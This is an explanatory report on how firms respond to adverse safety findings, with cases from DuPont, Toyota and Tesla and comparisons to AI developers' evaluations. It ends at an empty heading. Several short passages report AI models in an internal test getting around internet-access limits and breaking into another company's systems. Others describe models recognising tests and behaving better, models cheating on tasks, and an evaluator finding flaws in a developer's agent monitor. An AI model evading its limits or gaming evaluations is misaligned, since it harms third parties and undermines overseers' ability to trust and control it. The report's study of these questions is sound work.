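# How firms respond when safety evaluations find harm in their products, and what AI developers do

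## Adverse findings and the three ways to respond

Firms that sell cars, medicines, food or software sometimes learn that one of their products harms people or could do so. Many countries have laws about what the firm must then do, and agencies that enforce them. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees vehicles, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medicines, medical devices and most food. Even so, the firm makes most of the decisions. It knows the product best, often hears of the problem first, and pays for much of the remedy. Companies that develop the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now face the same kind of decision. They have less law to guide them, and they can change their products overnight.

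An adverse finding is evidence from a test, audit, study or incident that a product causes or could cause harm, whether or not anyone outside the firm knows about it. Marketing researchers use a narrower term, the product-harm crisis. *Marketing research on product-harm crises*, a review of that literature, defines it as a discrete event in which products prove defective and therefore dangerous to at least some customers. *What Is (and Isn't) a Product Recall?* (Astvansh, Antia and Tellis, 2024) adds that a crisis also needs publicity. Most adverse findings are never publicized. The paper's search of the Wall Street Journal found about four articles on recalls a year, while NHTSA alone supervised 25,450 recalls between 1966 and the end of 2021, or more than 450 a year.

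### Where findings come from, and who hears of them

Whoever makes a finding usually has the first say over who else learns of it, so the source matters a good deal.

A firm's own tests and complaint files are the easiest to keep private. Toyota learned of a wiring defect in its Prius cars in February 2018, opened an internal investigation, decided on August 30 to recall nearly a million of them, and told the US regulator, NHTSA, and the public in September. US law requires carmakers to notify the regulator, but Astvansh and colleagues found the law unclear on how soon, and cite evidence that some firms report late to protect their share price. AI developers also test their own models, and publish some of the results in a "system card" or model report when they release a model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three of the most detailed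 reports, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each contained useful details about the tests for chemical and biological misuse that the other two lacked, so someone who read only one would not have known what it left out.

Developers also bring in outside evaluators, and their agreement with each evaluator determines who learns what. When Scale AI announced a testing partnership with the US government's AI Safety Institute in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, it said developers could take the tests and then choose whether to share the results with the institute. Evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) described a lopsided relationship with no common standard for what their reports must contain. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI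 on five business days to examine the Astra model but got four. According to a voluntary standard in the field, an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more. Some evaluators publish their reports in full, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that developers' system cards frequently mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about their methods.

The terms for outside evaluators are now changing, at least in proposals. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses reviews in which evaluators work inside a developer with access much like an employee's. In the first of these, in March 2026, one person from the nonprofit METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.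 An outsider with only the public product could hardly have found them. After such a review, the public might get a detailed report, a summary, a bare statement that the review took place, or nothing. Charnock and colleagues want detailed reports at least every quarter, which the developer could redact only narrowly. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes telling the public less. The company and an oversight body would receive the whole record, while the public would receive a structured statement of the evaluation's scope, result and limitations.

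Academics and journalists need no such agreement, and publishing is their job. Researchers at West Virginia University reported to the US Environmental Protection Agency that Volkswagen's cars emitted more nitrogen dioxide than the law allowed, and the agency then found that the company had cheated on emissions tests. Volkswagen could not keep that finding private. The weakness of outside research is limited access. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that independent evaluators need access to both the system and information about it. The developer of a proprietary model controls both.

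Government bodies run their own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute has built a large team since November 2023 to measure capabilities that may pose risks. According to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the aim is to inform governments. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, has tested chatbots. Officials have the findings of such tests from the start, even if the public never sees them.

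Incidents are the hardest adverse findings to hide, because the people harmed know about them. They usually happen after release, but AI models can cause them earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal test got around the limits on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. When an incident harms another company, the developer can't decide alone who finds out about it.

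### Reformulation, withdrawal, contestation and silence

Reformulation means changing a product to make it less harmful while keeping it, or a direct replacement, on sale. For example, a biscuit maker that learns its frying oil is bad for the heart might switch to another oil.

Withdrawal means ending, suspending, restricting or cancelling the sale or release of a product. Growers and shops withdrew romaine lettuce from northern California in November 2018, after it tested positive for E. coli and people fell ill. A firm can also withdraw a product before customers get it, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it shelved the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra.

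Contestation means disputing the finding, its method, its meaning or the standing of those who made it. For example, a toy maker might reply that the laboratory tested a counterfeit, or heated the toy far beyond anything that could happen in a nursery. The toy maker leaves the toy unchanged, and sometimes it is right that no change was needed.

A firm can also keep quiet or put off deciding. General Motors and the airbag supplier Takata both knew about problems with their products for years before their notorious recalls, as Steinbach (2016) recounts in *Climbing Out of the Hole or Digging Deeper*, a dissertation on how firms handle recalls. Silence is hard to study because it leaves no document, but there is now a rough count for AI. Stephen Casper and three co-authors reviewed 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations for *Do Third-Party Frontier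 AI Evaluations Matter?*, which the Belfer Center published in November 2026. They picked out 211 adverse findings about identifiable models or developers, of which 179 met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and tied to the finding.

Companies probably did nothing about fewer than 154 of the findings, perhaps far fewer, because that count would include faults a developer fixed quietly or without crediting the evaluator. However, people outside the company cannot tell a quiet repair from no repair.

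Firms mix these responses. In 2014 Tesla found that the charging equipment for its cars could overheat and start a fire. It reformulated the equipment to deal with the defect, but its chief executive, Elon Musk, contested the term "recall" because owners did not have to bring their cars back.

Firms also move from one response to another. Johnson & Johnson was slow to act on early complaints about its medicines, began a string of large recalls in January 2010, and tried throughout to distance itself from the problem. Baxter Healthcare had recalled its contaminated blood thinner, heparin, two years earlier, and said clearly that the contamination came from suppliers in China. The FDA linked the heparin to as many as 81 deaths and never clearly linked any to Johnson & Johnson's products. Yet Baxter's sales held up, while Johnson & Johnson's US consumer sales in the last quarter of 2010 were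 nearly 30% lower than a year earlier. Steinbach attributes the difference to how well each response fitted the facts. That may be right, but two cases are too few to show it, and Johnson & Johnson's recalls ran through all its major divisions, which must have left it with less to sell.

Firms' responses change over time, so judging one at a single date can mislead. Toyota first made a minor recall over sudden acceleration in its cars. It made a major recall after a crash that drew enormous publicity, and NHTSA later reported that it had found no defect. Someone who looked only at the minor recall would describe Toyota's response differently from someone who waited for the major one.

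### The crisis-response scale and the meaning of "recall"

Other researchers have sorted company responses differently. The best-known scheme is the "company response continuum" that Siomkos and Kurzbard (1994) tested in *The Hidden Crisis in Product-harm Crisis Management*. It has four steps:

- **Denial:** the firm rejects any responsibility for the defective product.
- **Involuntary recall:** the firm recalls the product only after an agency orders it to.
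- **Voluntary recall:** the firm acts before the government steps in.
- **Super-effort:** the firm also communicates honestly, advertises the recall widely and makes it easy for customers, for instance with coupons or free samples.

The steps are ordered from worst to best, on the theory that consumers forgive a firm more when its response is at a higher step. To test this, Siomkos and Kurzbard gave 384 consumers a short account of a real case under invented company names. Half read about a hair-dryer that gave electric shocks, and half read about apple juice made from synthetic and possibly poisonous ingredients. Each account had 16 versions, which varied the firm's reputation, the reaction of press and regulators, and the firm's response. Twelve consumers read each version, then rated from 1 to 7 how dangerous the product seemed and whether the incident would put them off the company's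 other products.

On this evidence, the ladder is a weak predictor even of the outcomes it was designed to predict. For the hair-dryer, willingness to go on buying from the company rose in the predicted order, from 2.35 after denial through 2.48 and 2.67 to 3.06 after super-effort, but the effect was statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level. For the apple juice, the response made no reliable difference to future purchases. Readers thought the juice most dangerous after a forced recall, and equally dangerous after a voluntary recall and a denial. A good reputation helped in every comparison, though its effect on the hair-dryer's perceived danger was also significant only at the 10% level.

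The continuum also ranks how well a firm treats its customers, whereas reformulation, withdrawal and contestation describe what happens to the product, which is what matters for harm. Denial is one form of contestation, and a crude one, since a firm can accept a test result and still dispute what it means. The two kinds of recall differ in who initiated them, and either can end in a repair (reformulation) or in a refund and removal from sale (withdrawal). The continuum has no step for firms that stay silent. Unlike the threefold division, though, it shows whether the firm acted under orders.

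The line between voluntary and mandated recalls is blurry in practice, because a recall labelled "voluntary" may well have followed pressure from the regulator. According to Astvansh and colleagues, regulators prefer influencing firms to ordering recalls, and some lack the power to order them. NHTSA classed 21% of the recalls it supervised as "influenced", while the FDA classed about a third of 1% of its recalls between 2002 and 2020 as mandated or influenced.

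After reviewing 510 reports and interviewing 25 practitioners, Astvansh and colleagues defined a recall broadly, as anything an organisation does, by law or by choice, to stop people using consumer goods that are unsafe or break a regulation. The product doesn't have to be returned, and an update sent over the internet counts if it fixes a safety defect. Tesla and NHTSA clashed over this in 2021, when NHTSA was investigating 12 crashes connected with Tesla's Autopilot driving software. Tesla changed the software without telling the agency or the owners, and NHTSA reminded the company that the law required it to give notice.

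In law, the term "recall" applies to physical goods, not services. A chatbot used over the internet is a service, so a developer can change or remove it for safety reasons without this legally counting as a recall.

### The parts of an AI product

A chatbot or AI agent is built around a trained model, a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. The developer sets these numbers by training, which means adjusting them repeatedly until the model's output improves. Engineers do not write the model's behaviour line by line, so they cannot remove an unwanted behaviour by deleting the code for it. To change the model itself, the developer has to train it further.

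The parts around the model are easier to change than the model itself. One is the system prompt, the written instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Most users never see it, although the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with publishing its own. Other parts are safeguards, which are filters, monitors and access rules that limit harmful use or behaviour. For example, a filter may block a request for help with a nerve agent before the model answers, and an access rule may reserve advanced hacking help for vetted security firms.

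The last part is the means of delivery. Most leading developers keep their strongest models on their own servers, and customers send requests through an app or an API (a connection for other companies' software). This lets the developer change the model, prompt or safeguards for every customer at once, or switch the product off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters and run them on their own machines, where the developer's filters do not apply unless the user installs them. The developer can release a safer version, but that does not remove the old copies.

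One finding can therefore have several remedies. If a chatbot explains how to make a poison, its developer might retrain the model, reword the system prompt, add a filter, limit the product to approved customers or take it down. The first three count as reformulation and the last two as withdrawal. With an open-weight model, most of these remedies don't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

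In a typical safety evaluation, an evaluator gives the AI system a series of questions or staged situations and analyses what it does. Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether the model can break into a computer network; others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things that nobody asked for; still others examine the company's own safety practices. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, describes a two-step process in which developers first assess whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability. If it has, they add safeguards, then evaluate whether these work and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A result therefore means little unless the reader knows which version was tested, because a model stripped of its safeguards may fail badly on a request that the product on sale refuses.

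The measurements are also less settled than a test for bacteria in lettuce. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to conclude much from results beyond the specific settings of the test. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Cotra (2026) goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that there is no settled method for measuring the gravest risk, that a system might try to undermine human control. Cotra adds that when a model scores well on tests of its alignment (how far it does what people intend), it is hard to tell whether training merely taught it to pass them. Mallen still thinks the findings can be useful evidence. He cites fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they are not pursuing a long-term goal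 beyond it.

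## How costs and expected penalties decide the response

Economists who study deterrence mostly start from Gary Becker's 1968 account of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the expected penalty. A firm's expected penalty is the loss it would suffer if a court, a regulator or its customers held it to account, multiplied by the chance that they do. A firm that cares only about money will not fix a harmful product when the fix would cost more than the expected penalty.

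The model below applies this idea to contesting a finding, reformulating a product and withdrawing it. It is a simplification made for this report, not a published result, and its numbers are invented.

### A simple model of the choice

Call the profit from the unchanged product R. Each response then has a payoff:

- **Contest: R − k − pL.** The firm keeps its full profit and pays k for lawyers, rival studies and publicity. It faces a chance p of a loss L, which covers fines, damages and lost custom.
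- **Reformulate: R − q − F − p′L.** The firm pays a one-off cost F to change the product. It also loses q in profit, because the new version is worse or dearer to make. The chance of the loss falls from p to p′.
- **Withdraw: W.** This is the profit from any replacement product, less the cost of leaving the market.

Contesting and reformulating both keep R, so it cancels out when the firm compares them. Reformulation beats contestation when

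F + q < k + (p − p′)L

The left side is the cost of the change. The right side is what the change saves, which is the cost of the fight plus the reduction in the expected penalty. High profits therefore don't make a firm more likely to defend a product than to fix it, unless the fix reduces those profits. They only make withdrawal less attractive.

Now take R = 100, L = 200, k = 5, q = 5, p′ = 0.02 and W = 0, and vary the other two numbers.

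| Cost of the change (F) | Chance of the loss if unchanged (p) | Contest | Reformulate | Withdraw | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 75 | 81 | 0 | Reformulate |
| 40 | 0.1 | 75 | 51 | 0 | Contest |
| 40 | 0.6 | −25 | 51 | 0 | Reformulate |
| 110 | 0.6 | −25 | −19 | 0 | Withdraw |

Reformulation costs more in the second row than in the first, while the harm and the quality of the evidence stay the same. The higher cost leads the firm to contest the finding instead of reformulating the product. At that cost, p would have to rise above 0.22 for reformulation to be the better choice again. In the last row, reformulation still beats contestation, but both lose money, so the firm gives up the product.

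Harm to other people affects these calculations only through the expected penalty, pL, so harm that nobody ever traces to the firm has no effect on them. The calculations also have no term for whether the finding is true, although a firm with a good defence presumably faces a lower p.

The model also leaves out the option of staying silent. A firm that says nothing saves k and probably lowers p, since fewer people know there is anything to pursue. If the finding becomes public anyway, L may well be larger because the firm concealed it.

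### DuPont's choice in 1984

Firms rarely publish their figures for such a choice, but lawsuits revealed some from DuPont, which used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used the company's internal documents to reconstruct a decision it made in May 1984. DuPont already knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood. It had just found the chemical in tap water near its plant in West Virginia.

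The executives could stop using PFOA, keep using it but burn the waste, or carry on as before. They carried on as before, told nobody outside the company, and more than doubled production.

Stopping would have put $100–200 million of profit a year at risk, which Shapira and Zingales value at about $1.1 billion in 1984 terms. Burning the waste would have cost far less, at $1 million to build an incinerator and $1 million a year to run it, or about $19 million in total in 1984 terms. Incineration was the closest option to reformulation in this case, although it would have changed the factory and not the Teflon.

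DuPont's lawyers and managers expected the legal penalties to be large, and called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue". The amount DuPont eventually paid was worth about $100 million in 1984. So the incinerator was worth buying for shareholders only if the chance of being caught was above 19%. This threshold comes from the simple model, with F = 19, L = 100 and everything else set to zero.

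Shapira and Zingales think DuPont's chance of being caught must have been below 19%, though nobody at the company seems to have written down an estimate. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency offered chemical companies reduced penalties if they disclosed risks they had failed to report. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined, so weak regulation had evidently let most offenders go undetected. DuPont was also unlucky. The farmers who first sued found a lawyer who had spent his career defending chemical companies and knew what to look for in their files. Later plaintiffs obtained candid emails that a DuPont lawyer had written in the early days of email, when staff did not realise that the company's servers kept everything.

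The 19% is a rough figure. It assumes that an incinerator would have removed all of the liability, but by 1984 DuPont had been releasing PFOA for 33 years and would presumably have been liable for some of that anyway. If the incinerator had prevented only half the penalties, the break-even chance would have been about 38%, and doing nothing would have looked even better. But the calculation also leaves out damage to DuPont's reputation, and including it would lower the figure.

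Shapira and Zingales put the cost of the pollution at $369 million, counting only the medical costs and deaths from six diseases among the 70,000 people living nearest. For society as a whole, a $19 million incinerator would have been well worth building, but DuPont would have paid for it and other people would have had most of the benefit.

### The value of delay

DuPont's penalties came to well over $1 billion, not adjusted for inflation. They were worth so much less in 1984 because the company did not have to pay them for decades and could earn a return on the money in the meantime. Shapira and Zingales discount them at 9.8% a year, the interest rate on short-term US government debt at the time.

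They sum up the effect by equating $1 billion in 2017 with $100 million in 1984. But at their discount rate, a single payment of $1 billion in 2017 would be worth only about $46 million in 1984. The total is roughly $100 million because DuPont took on more than $470 million of the bill around 2005, well before the final $670 million settlement in 2017.

Delay has the same effect on the invented firm in the table. If the loss of 200 comes after ten years and the firm discounts it at 10% a year, the loss is worth only 77 today. In the first row, contestation now pays 87 and reformulation 83, so the firm contests the finding instead of making a cheap fix. In the last row, contestation pays 49, so the firm contests instead of withdrawing the product. Reformulation remains the better choice only in the third row, where it pays 53 and contestation pays 49.

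Delay also lets a firm keep earning profit from the unchanged product. At DuPont, one year of the profit at risk from stopping was at least as large as the entire discounted legal bill. A firm may also have an honest reason to wait, since early findings are sometimes wrong and a hasty change may be wasted. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which motive a firm has, because both lead it to ask for more research.

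Courts could remove part of the advantage by charging interest from the date of the harm, and Shapira and Zingales propose redesigning the rules on such interest. If the rate matched the firm's own discount rate, putting off the penalty would save it nothing.

### Why a firm might prefer not to know

The discussion so far assumes that the firm already has an adverse finding. A firm can often avoid getting one by not running the test, and a law that forces it to publish the results may make skipping the test more tempting.

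Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model how firms decide whether to test their products and disclose the results. Many firms each sell a different product, and nobody yet knows how risky each product is. Each firm decides whether to pay for a test, which costs some firms more than others. A firm that tests learns how harmful its product is, and must publish the result if disclosure is mandatory but can withhold it if disclosure is voluntary. Each firm then sets a price, and consumers decide whether to buy.

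A firm that can choose which results to disclose publishes good ones and withholds bad ones. Consumers are only somewhat suspicious of a firm that publishes no results, because it may not have tested.

Here is an invented example of how this affects the incentive to test. Suppose half of all products are safe and half are dangerous. A firm earns 10 if consumers know its product is safe, 2 if they know it is dangerous, and 5 if they know that nobody has tested it. Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests earns 6 on average, against 5 for one that doesn't, so the test is worth 1. Under voluntary disclosure, a silent firm might earn 4, since consumers suspect some silent firms of hiding bad results. A firm that tests then earns 10 if it discloses a good result and 4 if it hides a bad one. That averages 7, against 4 for a firm that doesn't test, so the test is worth 3. If the test costs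 2, the firm will run it only where the law allows it to hide the result.

A duty to disclose therefore yields more information from each test but leads firms to run fewer tests. Polinsky and Shavell proved that society can be better off with or without the duty, but they could not find a simple condition that determines which.

The result depends on consumers being unable to tell whether a silent firm never tested or tested and kept quiet. Similarly, when an AI developer's model report omits a test, readers often can't tell whether the developer skipped it or ran it and disliked the result.

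The result also depends on liability. It holds when firms are not liable at all and when they are liable only for carelessness. Under strict liability, where the firm pays for any harm however careful it was, consumers expect full compensation and have no reason to care about the risk, so the disclosure rule makes no difference. This assumes that the firm actually pays, and DuPont's neighbours waited decades for compensation.

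In the model, the firm decides how carefully to make its product before it sees the test result, and cannot improve the product afterwards. This is an important limitation because, in practice, finding out what to fix is one of the best reasons to test. A firm that may keep its results private can still repair the product quietly, which counts in favour of voluntary disclosure, but it has less reason to do so than a firm that must publish.

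Polinsky and Shavell say that making the tests compulsory as well would be best if regulators knew exactly which tests to demand, but regulators rarely do. US rules, for example, require bicycle manufacturers to test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one.

Some evidence suggests that executives think this way. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta knew from its own research that Instagram was harming teenage girls. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then emailed two senior colleagues suggesting that the company do less of this kind of research, according to 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* (2026). He remarked that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff". The email came out in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, as AppleInsider's *Mark Zuckerberg continues to blame Apple for Meta's problems* recounts.

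Once the press had the research, Meta was in much the same position as a firm required to disclose its findings. It had paid for the studies and could not hide the results, while a competitor that had apparently done no such studies had nothing to explain. The email is evidence of what Zuckerberg was considering, but it doesn't establish that Meta then cut its research.

DuPont had a similar incentive. Shapira and Zingales argue that US chemicals law gave manufacturers a reason not to look for bad news about their own products, because it relied on them to report it. DuPont's executives repeatedly decided against paying for further study of PFOA, and an in-house lawyer held workshops to teach staff to avoid leaving written records of PFOA's effects.

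### Paying for doubt

A firm that contests a finding is trying to lower p, the chance of being held to account, which the simple model treats as outside the firm's control. Two formal papers describe how that might work, one through the public's view of the evidence and the other through the reputation of whoever presents it.

*Manufacturing Doubt* (Bramoullé and Orset, 2015) models scientists, citizens, a government, and an industry that acts as one firm. The scientists run experiments and estimate how likely the industry's pollution is to be harmful. The industry then decides how much reassuring evidence to produce, at a fixed cost for each piece. Citizens revise their beliefs based on everything they have heard, and the government sets a pollution limit according to those beliefs.

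When scientists think harm is unlikely, the industry does nothing, because regulation would be light anyway. As scientists become more worried, it spends more, always just enough to hold citizens' belief at the same low level. Past a certain threshold, it abruptly stops. In one numerical example, citizens go on thinking there is a 30% chance of harm until scientists are 97% sure. By the paper's formula, keeping citizens at 30% takes the industry about five pieces of evidence when scientists are 90% sure, and about seven just before it gives up. It stops abruptly because a small campaign hardly moves people who are nearly certain, so the industry must either pay for a large one or run none.

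If this is right, firms will at first contest evidence of harm more as it gets stronger, and a firm that is fighting hardest may be close to conceding. Bramoullé and Orset say the tobacco industry's sudden changes of official position are consistent with the model, but they do not test it against data.

These results all depend on the assumption that citizens treat the industry's evidence as if it came from independent scientists. They might because the industry has hidden its funding, or because journalists give both sides equal space. If citizens discounted industry studies, reassuring them would cost more, so the industry would stop trying sooner or never start.

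A firm can also try to discredit those who report a problem. *Merchants of Doubt* (Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon, 2020) models three players: a firm that wants no regulation, a campaign group, and a policymaker who must rely on the group to learn how serious a problem is. A moderate group lobbies only if the problem is serious, whereas a radical one always lobbies. The firm first commissions an investigation into the group's bias and publishes the result. The group then learns how serious the problem is and decides whether to lobby. Finally, the policymaker decides whether to act, which takes time and effort whatever policy results.

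In their example, the policymaker initially sees a 10% chance that the group is radical. The firm rigs the investigation so that it always labels a radical group "radical", but also gives that label to a moderate group half the time. Although the policymaker knows about the rigging and allows for it, a verdict of "radical" still raises the estimate to 18%.

That small rise can be enough to stop a policy. Suppose, in the same example, that there is a 30% chance the problem is serious, and the policymaker will act only if at least 75% sure that it is. Without the investigation, hearing from the group would make the policymaker 81% sure. After a verdict of "radical", the policymaker would be only 70% sure, so there would be no new policy. Overall, the investigation cuts the chance of any new policy from 37% to just under 14%. The firm runs a risk, because a verdict of "moderate" clears the group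 completely, and the group then gets the strictest policy if it lobbies.

Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon found that this is profitable only if making policy has a fixed cost in a middle range. If there were no fixed cost, a policymaker with doubts would choose a milder policy instead of none. With a very high cost, the policymaker would never act anyway, so the firm would not need to spend the money.

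The firm must also commit to publishing the investigation even if it clears the campaign group, though a real firm would be tempted to withhold such a result. As an alternative, they suggest a think tank that employs both respected academics and ideologues, so that nobody is sure how far to trust it. Under some conditions this works just as well. They also found that the firm gains more from doubt when people trust the campaign group, since a group that nobody believes is no threat.

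Firms seem to argue about the science first and lobby if that fails. West (2023), in *How Organizations Engage in Scientific Discourse to Influence Stakeholders and Regulatory Policy*, studied the drafting of the 2015–2020 US dietary guidelines, using nearly 30,000 public comments and official lobbying records. A committee of scientists wrote a report, which government departments then turned into guidelines. Organisations were more likely to lobby if they had first tried to influence the scientists and were unhappy with the outcome, and lobbying peaked just after the committee published its report. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that firms spread the cost of contesting a finding over several stages and can stop if an early one succeeds.

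### Managers who disagree, or believe their own defence

All these models treat a firm as a single decision-maker who weighs costs and benefits, but DuPont was divided over PFOA in 1984. Its medical and legal departments favoured giving up the chemical, but the heads of the business units feared for a very profitable product line and prevailed.

It is also unclear whether the people at the meeting thought they were trading other people's health for money. Shapira and Zingales found no clear evidence that senior managers consciously decided to harm anyone. The memo on the meeting recorded a "consensus" that long-term exposure to low levels of PFOA was not a health hazard, but it omitted important facts that others in the company knew. Three years earlier, for instance, DuPont had monitored seven babies born to women who worked with PFOA. Two had defects of the eyes and nostrils, and the company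 moved its female workers out of the unit. A manager who had read only the memo might have defended the product sincerely.

The simple model can accommodate managers who believe their own defence, since they will put p and L lower than an outsider would. But almost any decision can be explained afterwards by some belief about p. The model is therefore useful only if p can be estimated from something other than the firm's decision, as the 1991 amnesty allows for chemicals, or if the costs change and the firm's response changes with them.

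Disagreements between departments are harder to account for, because the costs fall on different people at different times. The business unit would have paid for an incinerator out of its current profits, while the legal bill fell on whoever was running DuPont decades later. According to Shapira and Zingales, by the time the PFOA story broke, the people who had mattered in the 1980s had died, retired or escaped mention in the press. A manager who will retire in ten years may give no weight to a penalty that arrives in twenty, even if it is certain.

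The model therefore probably understates managers' incentive to leave a product alone, at least when its harm takes years to appear. If customers fall ill within days, as with contaminated lettuce, the managers who made the decision are still at the company and can be held responsible.

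## What made reformulation cheap or costly in other industries

In 1984 DuPont passed up a cheap incinerator for its PFOA waste. Two years later it supported international limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which it sold as Freon, and in 1988 it promised to stop making them, though they brought in about $600 million a year. One reason for the difference is that the CFC problem was public from the start, while hardly anyone outside DuPont knew about PFOA. The other is that DuPont stood to profit from replacing CFCs if its competitors had to replace them too.

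### DuPont and the ozone layer

Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) wrote *There's Money in the Air*, their account of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), with help from DuPont officials. General Motors' laboratories discovered CFCs in the 1920s, and refrigerator makers liked them because they were cheap and non-toxic. Other industries later used them in spray cans, in insulating foam and to clean electronic parts. By the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

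In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from the ultraviolet rays that cause skin cancer. Nearly all the CFCs released by then were still in the atmosphere. Molina and Rowland argued that the chemicals drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine converts ozone into oxygen and is left unchanged, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules.

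DuPont contested the theory but promised to stop production "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". DuPont and other chemical companies put $3–5 million into academic research, and DuPont asked Congress and the regulators to wait two or three years for the results. A spokesman warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans.

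In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would remove CFCs from its spray cans. Other DuPont customers followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Federal agencies then proposed to phase out non-essential aerosol uses. These changes came too fast for DuPont to bring a less harmful propellant to market.

Losing the aerosol market left US factories with too much capacity, and inflation-adjusted CFC prices stayed flat for more than a decade. European governments rejected the American approach, so European producers went on selling CFCs for spray cans. By one estimate, US manufacturers lost 20% of the global market because of the ban.

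By the late 1970s DuPont's scientists had identified several substitutes for CFCs in their remaining uses, but all were too toxic or too expensive. In the early 1980s the pressure to improve them disappeared. The National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of ozone loss to 2–4%, from the 10–15% scientists had expected, and the Reagan administration had little interest in further regulation. DuPont stopped funding its research on alternatives. Richard Heckert, who later became chairman, explained that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

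In 1985, British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, a far larger and faster loss than anyone had predicted. By 1986, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the lost aerosol sales. That June, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began to reassess the evidence. They found that continued growth would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario they tested, and the company concluded that production should not rise above its existing level. In September, DuPont announced its support for international limits.

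Customers in a growing market will not stay with a chemical whose supply cannot grow. DuPont and its competitors understood that even a cap would eventually lead customers to switch to substitutes.

### Why the substitutes needed a worldwide rule

DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much as the two main CFCs. Buyers would not pay that for a fluid that did the same job if they could still buy CFCs.

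CFCs made up only a small part of the cost of the products that contained them. Suppose a refrigerator sells for $500 and contains $2 worth of CFCs (both numbers are invented). A substitute at ten times the price would add $18, which is less than 4% of the refrigerator's price. A manufacturer that switched alone would have to absorb the $18 or charge more than its competitors for a refrigerator that worked no better. If every manufacturer had to switch, none would be at a disadvantage, and their chemical supplier would take in $20 per refrigerator instead of $2.

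DuPont therefore needed a rule on CFCs, and the aerosol ban had shown why it should also cover other countries. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont's support for the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that required a 50% cut in CFC production by 2000, depended partly on assurances that European producers would gain no advantage from it.

DuPont also expected to do better than most of its rivals after the change. CFCs had become a commodity with poor margins. The substitutes required sophisticated chemical engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars in investment, which would keep small producers out, and DuPont had already made some progress on developing them. In the payoff model, the profit lost by changing the product (q) had become a gain.

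Timing was still disputed. The industries that used CFCs worried less about the price of substitutes than about having to scrap working equipment. DuPont wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted 10.

### Science or profit?

In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7–3%, and by up to 6% in winter. Within a week DuPont announced that it would phase out all CFCs. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported that three weeks before the announcement, Heckert had said the company did not intend to halt production, because the evidence did not yet show a need for dramatic cuts. Three senators had recently written to remind DuPont of its old promise, but DuPont said their letter did not affect its decision.

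DuPont said it had simply followed the science. One of its officials told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect of the decision that week. Maxwell and Briscoe are sceptical, arguing that DuPont had in effect chosen substitutes in 1986, when it understood what they could earn, so there was little left to discuss in 1988. A manager at its British rival ICI also thought the announcement did not change DuPont's position much. DuPont's head of external affairs was keen to announce first and get most of the public credit.

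Neither account is enough by itself. The commercial case for a worldwide ban already existed before 1986, since CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s and DuPont had identified possible substitutes. By 1986, new evidence had made strict regulation in the United States more likely. But DuPont was slower to follow the science than it claimed. Aircraft measurements tied chlorine to the Antarctic hole in the autumn of 1987, months before Heckert said that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Most plausibly, the science made regulation likely, and the substitutes gave DuPont a reason to help shape it instead of fighting it.

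The profits were also less secure than DuPont had hoped. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning, or to processes that needed no cleaning, without waiting for DuPont's replacement solvent. This undercut the most profitable part of the remaining CFC business. Congress then imposed a windfall tax on CFCs. A firm that supports regulation to sell a replacement can't be sure customers will want it.

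### The UK soft drinks levy

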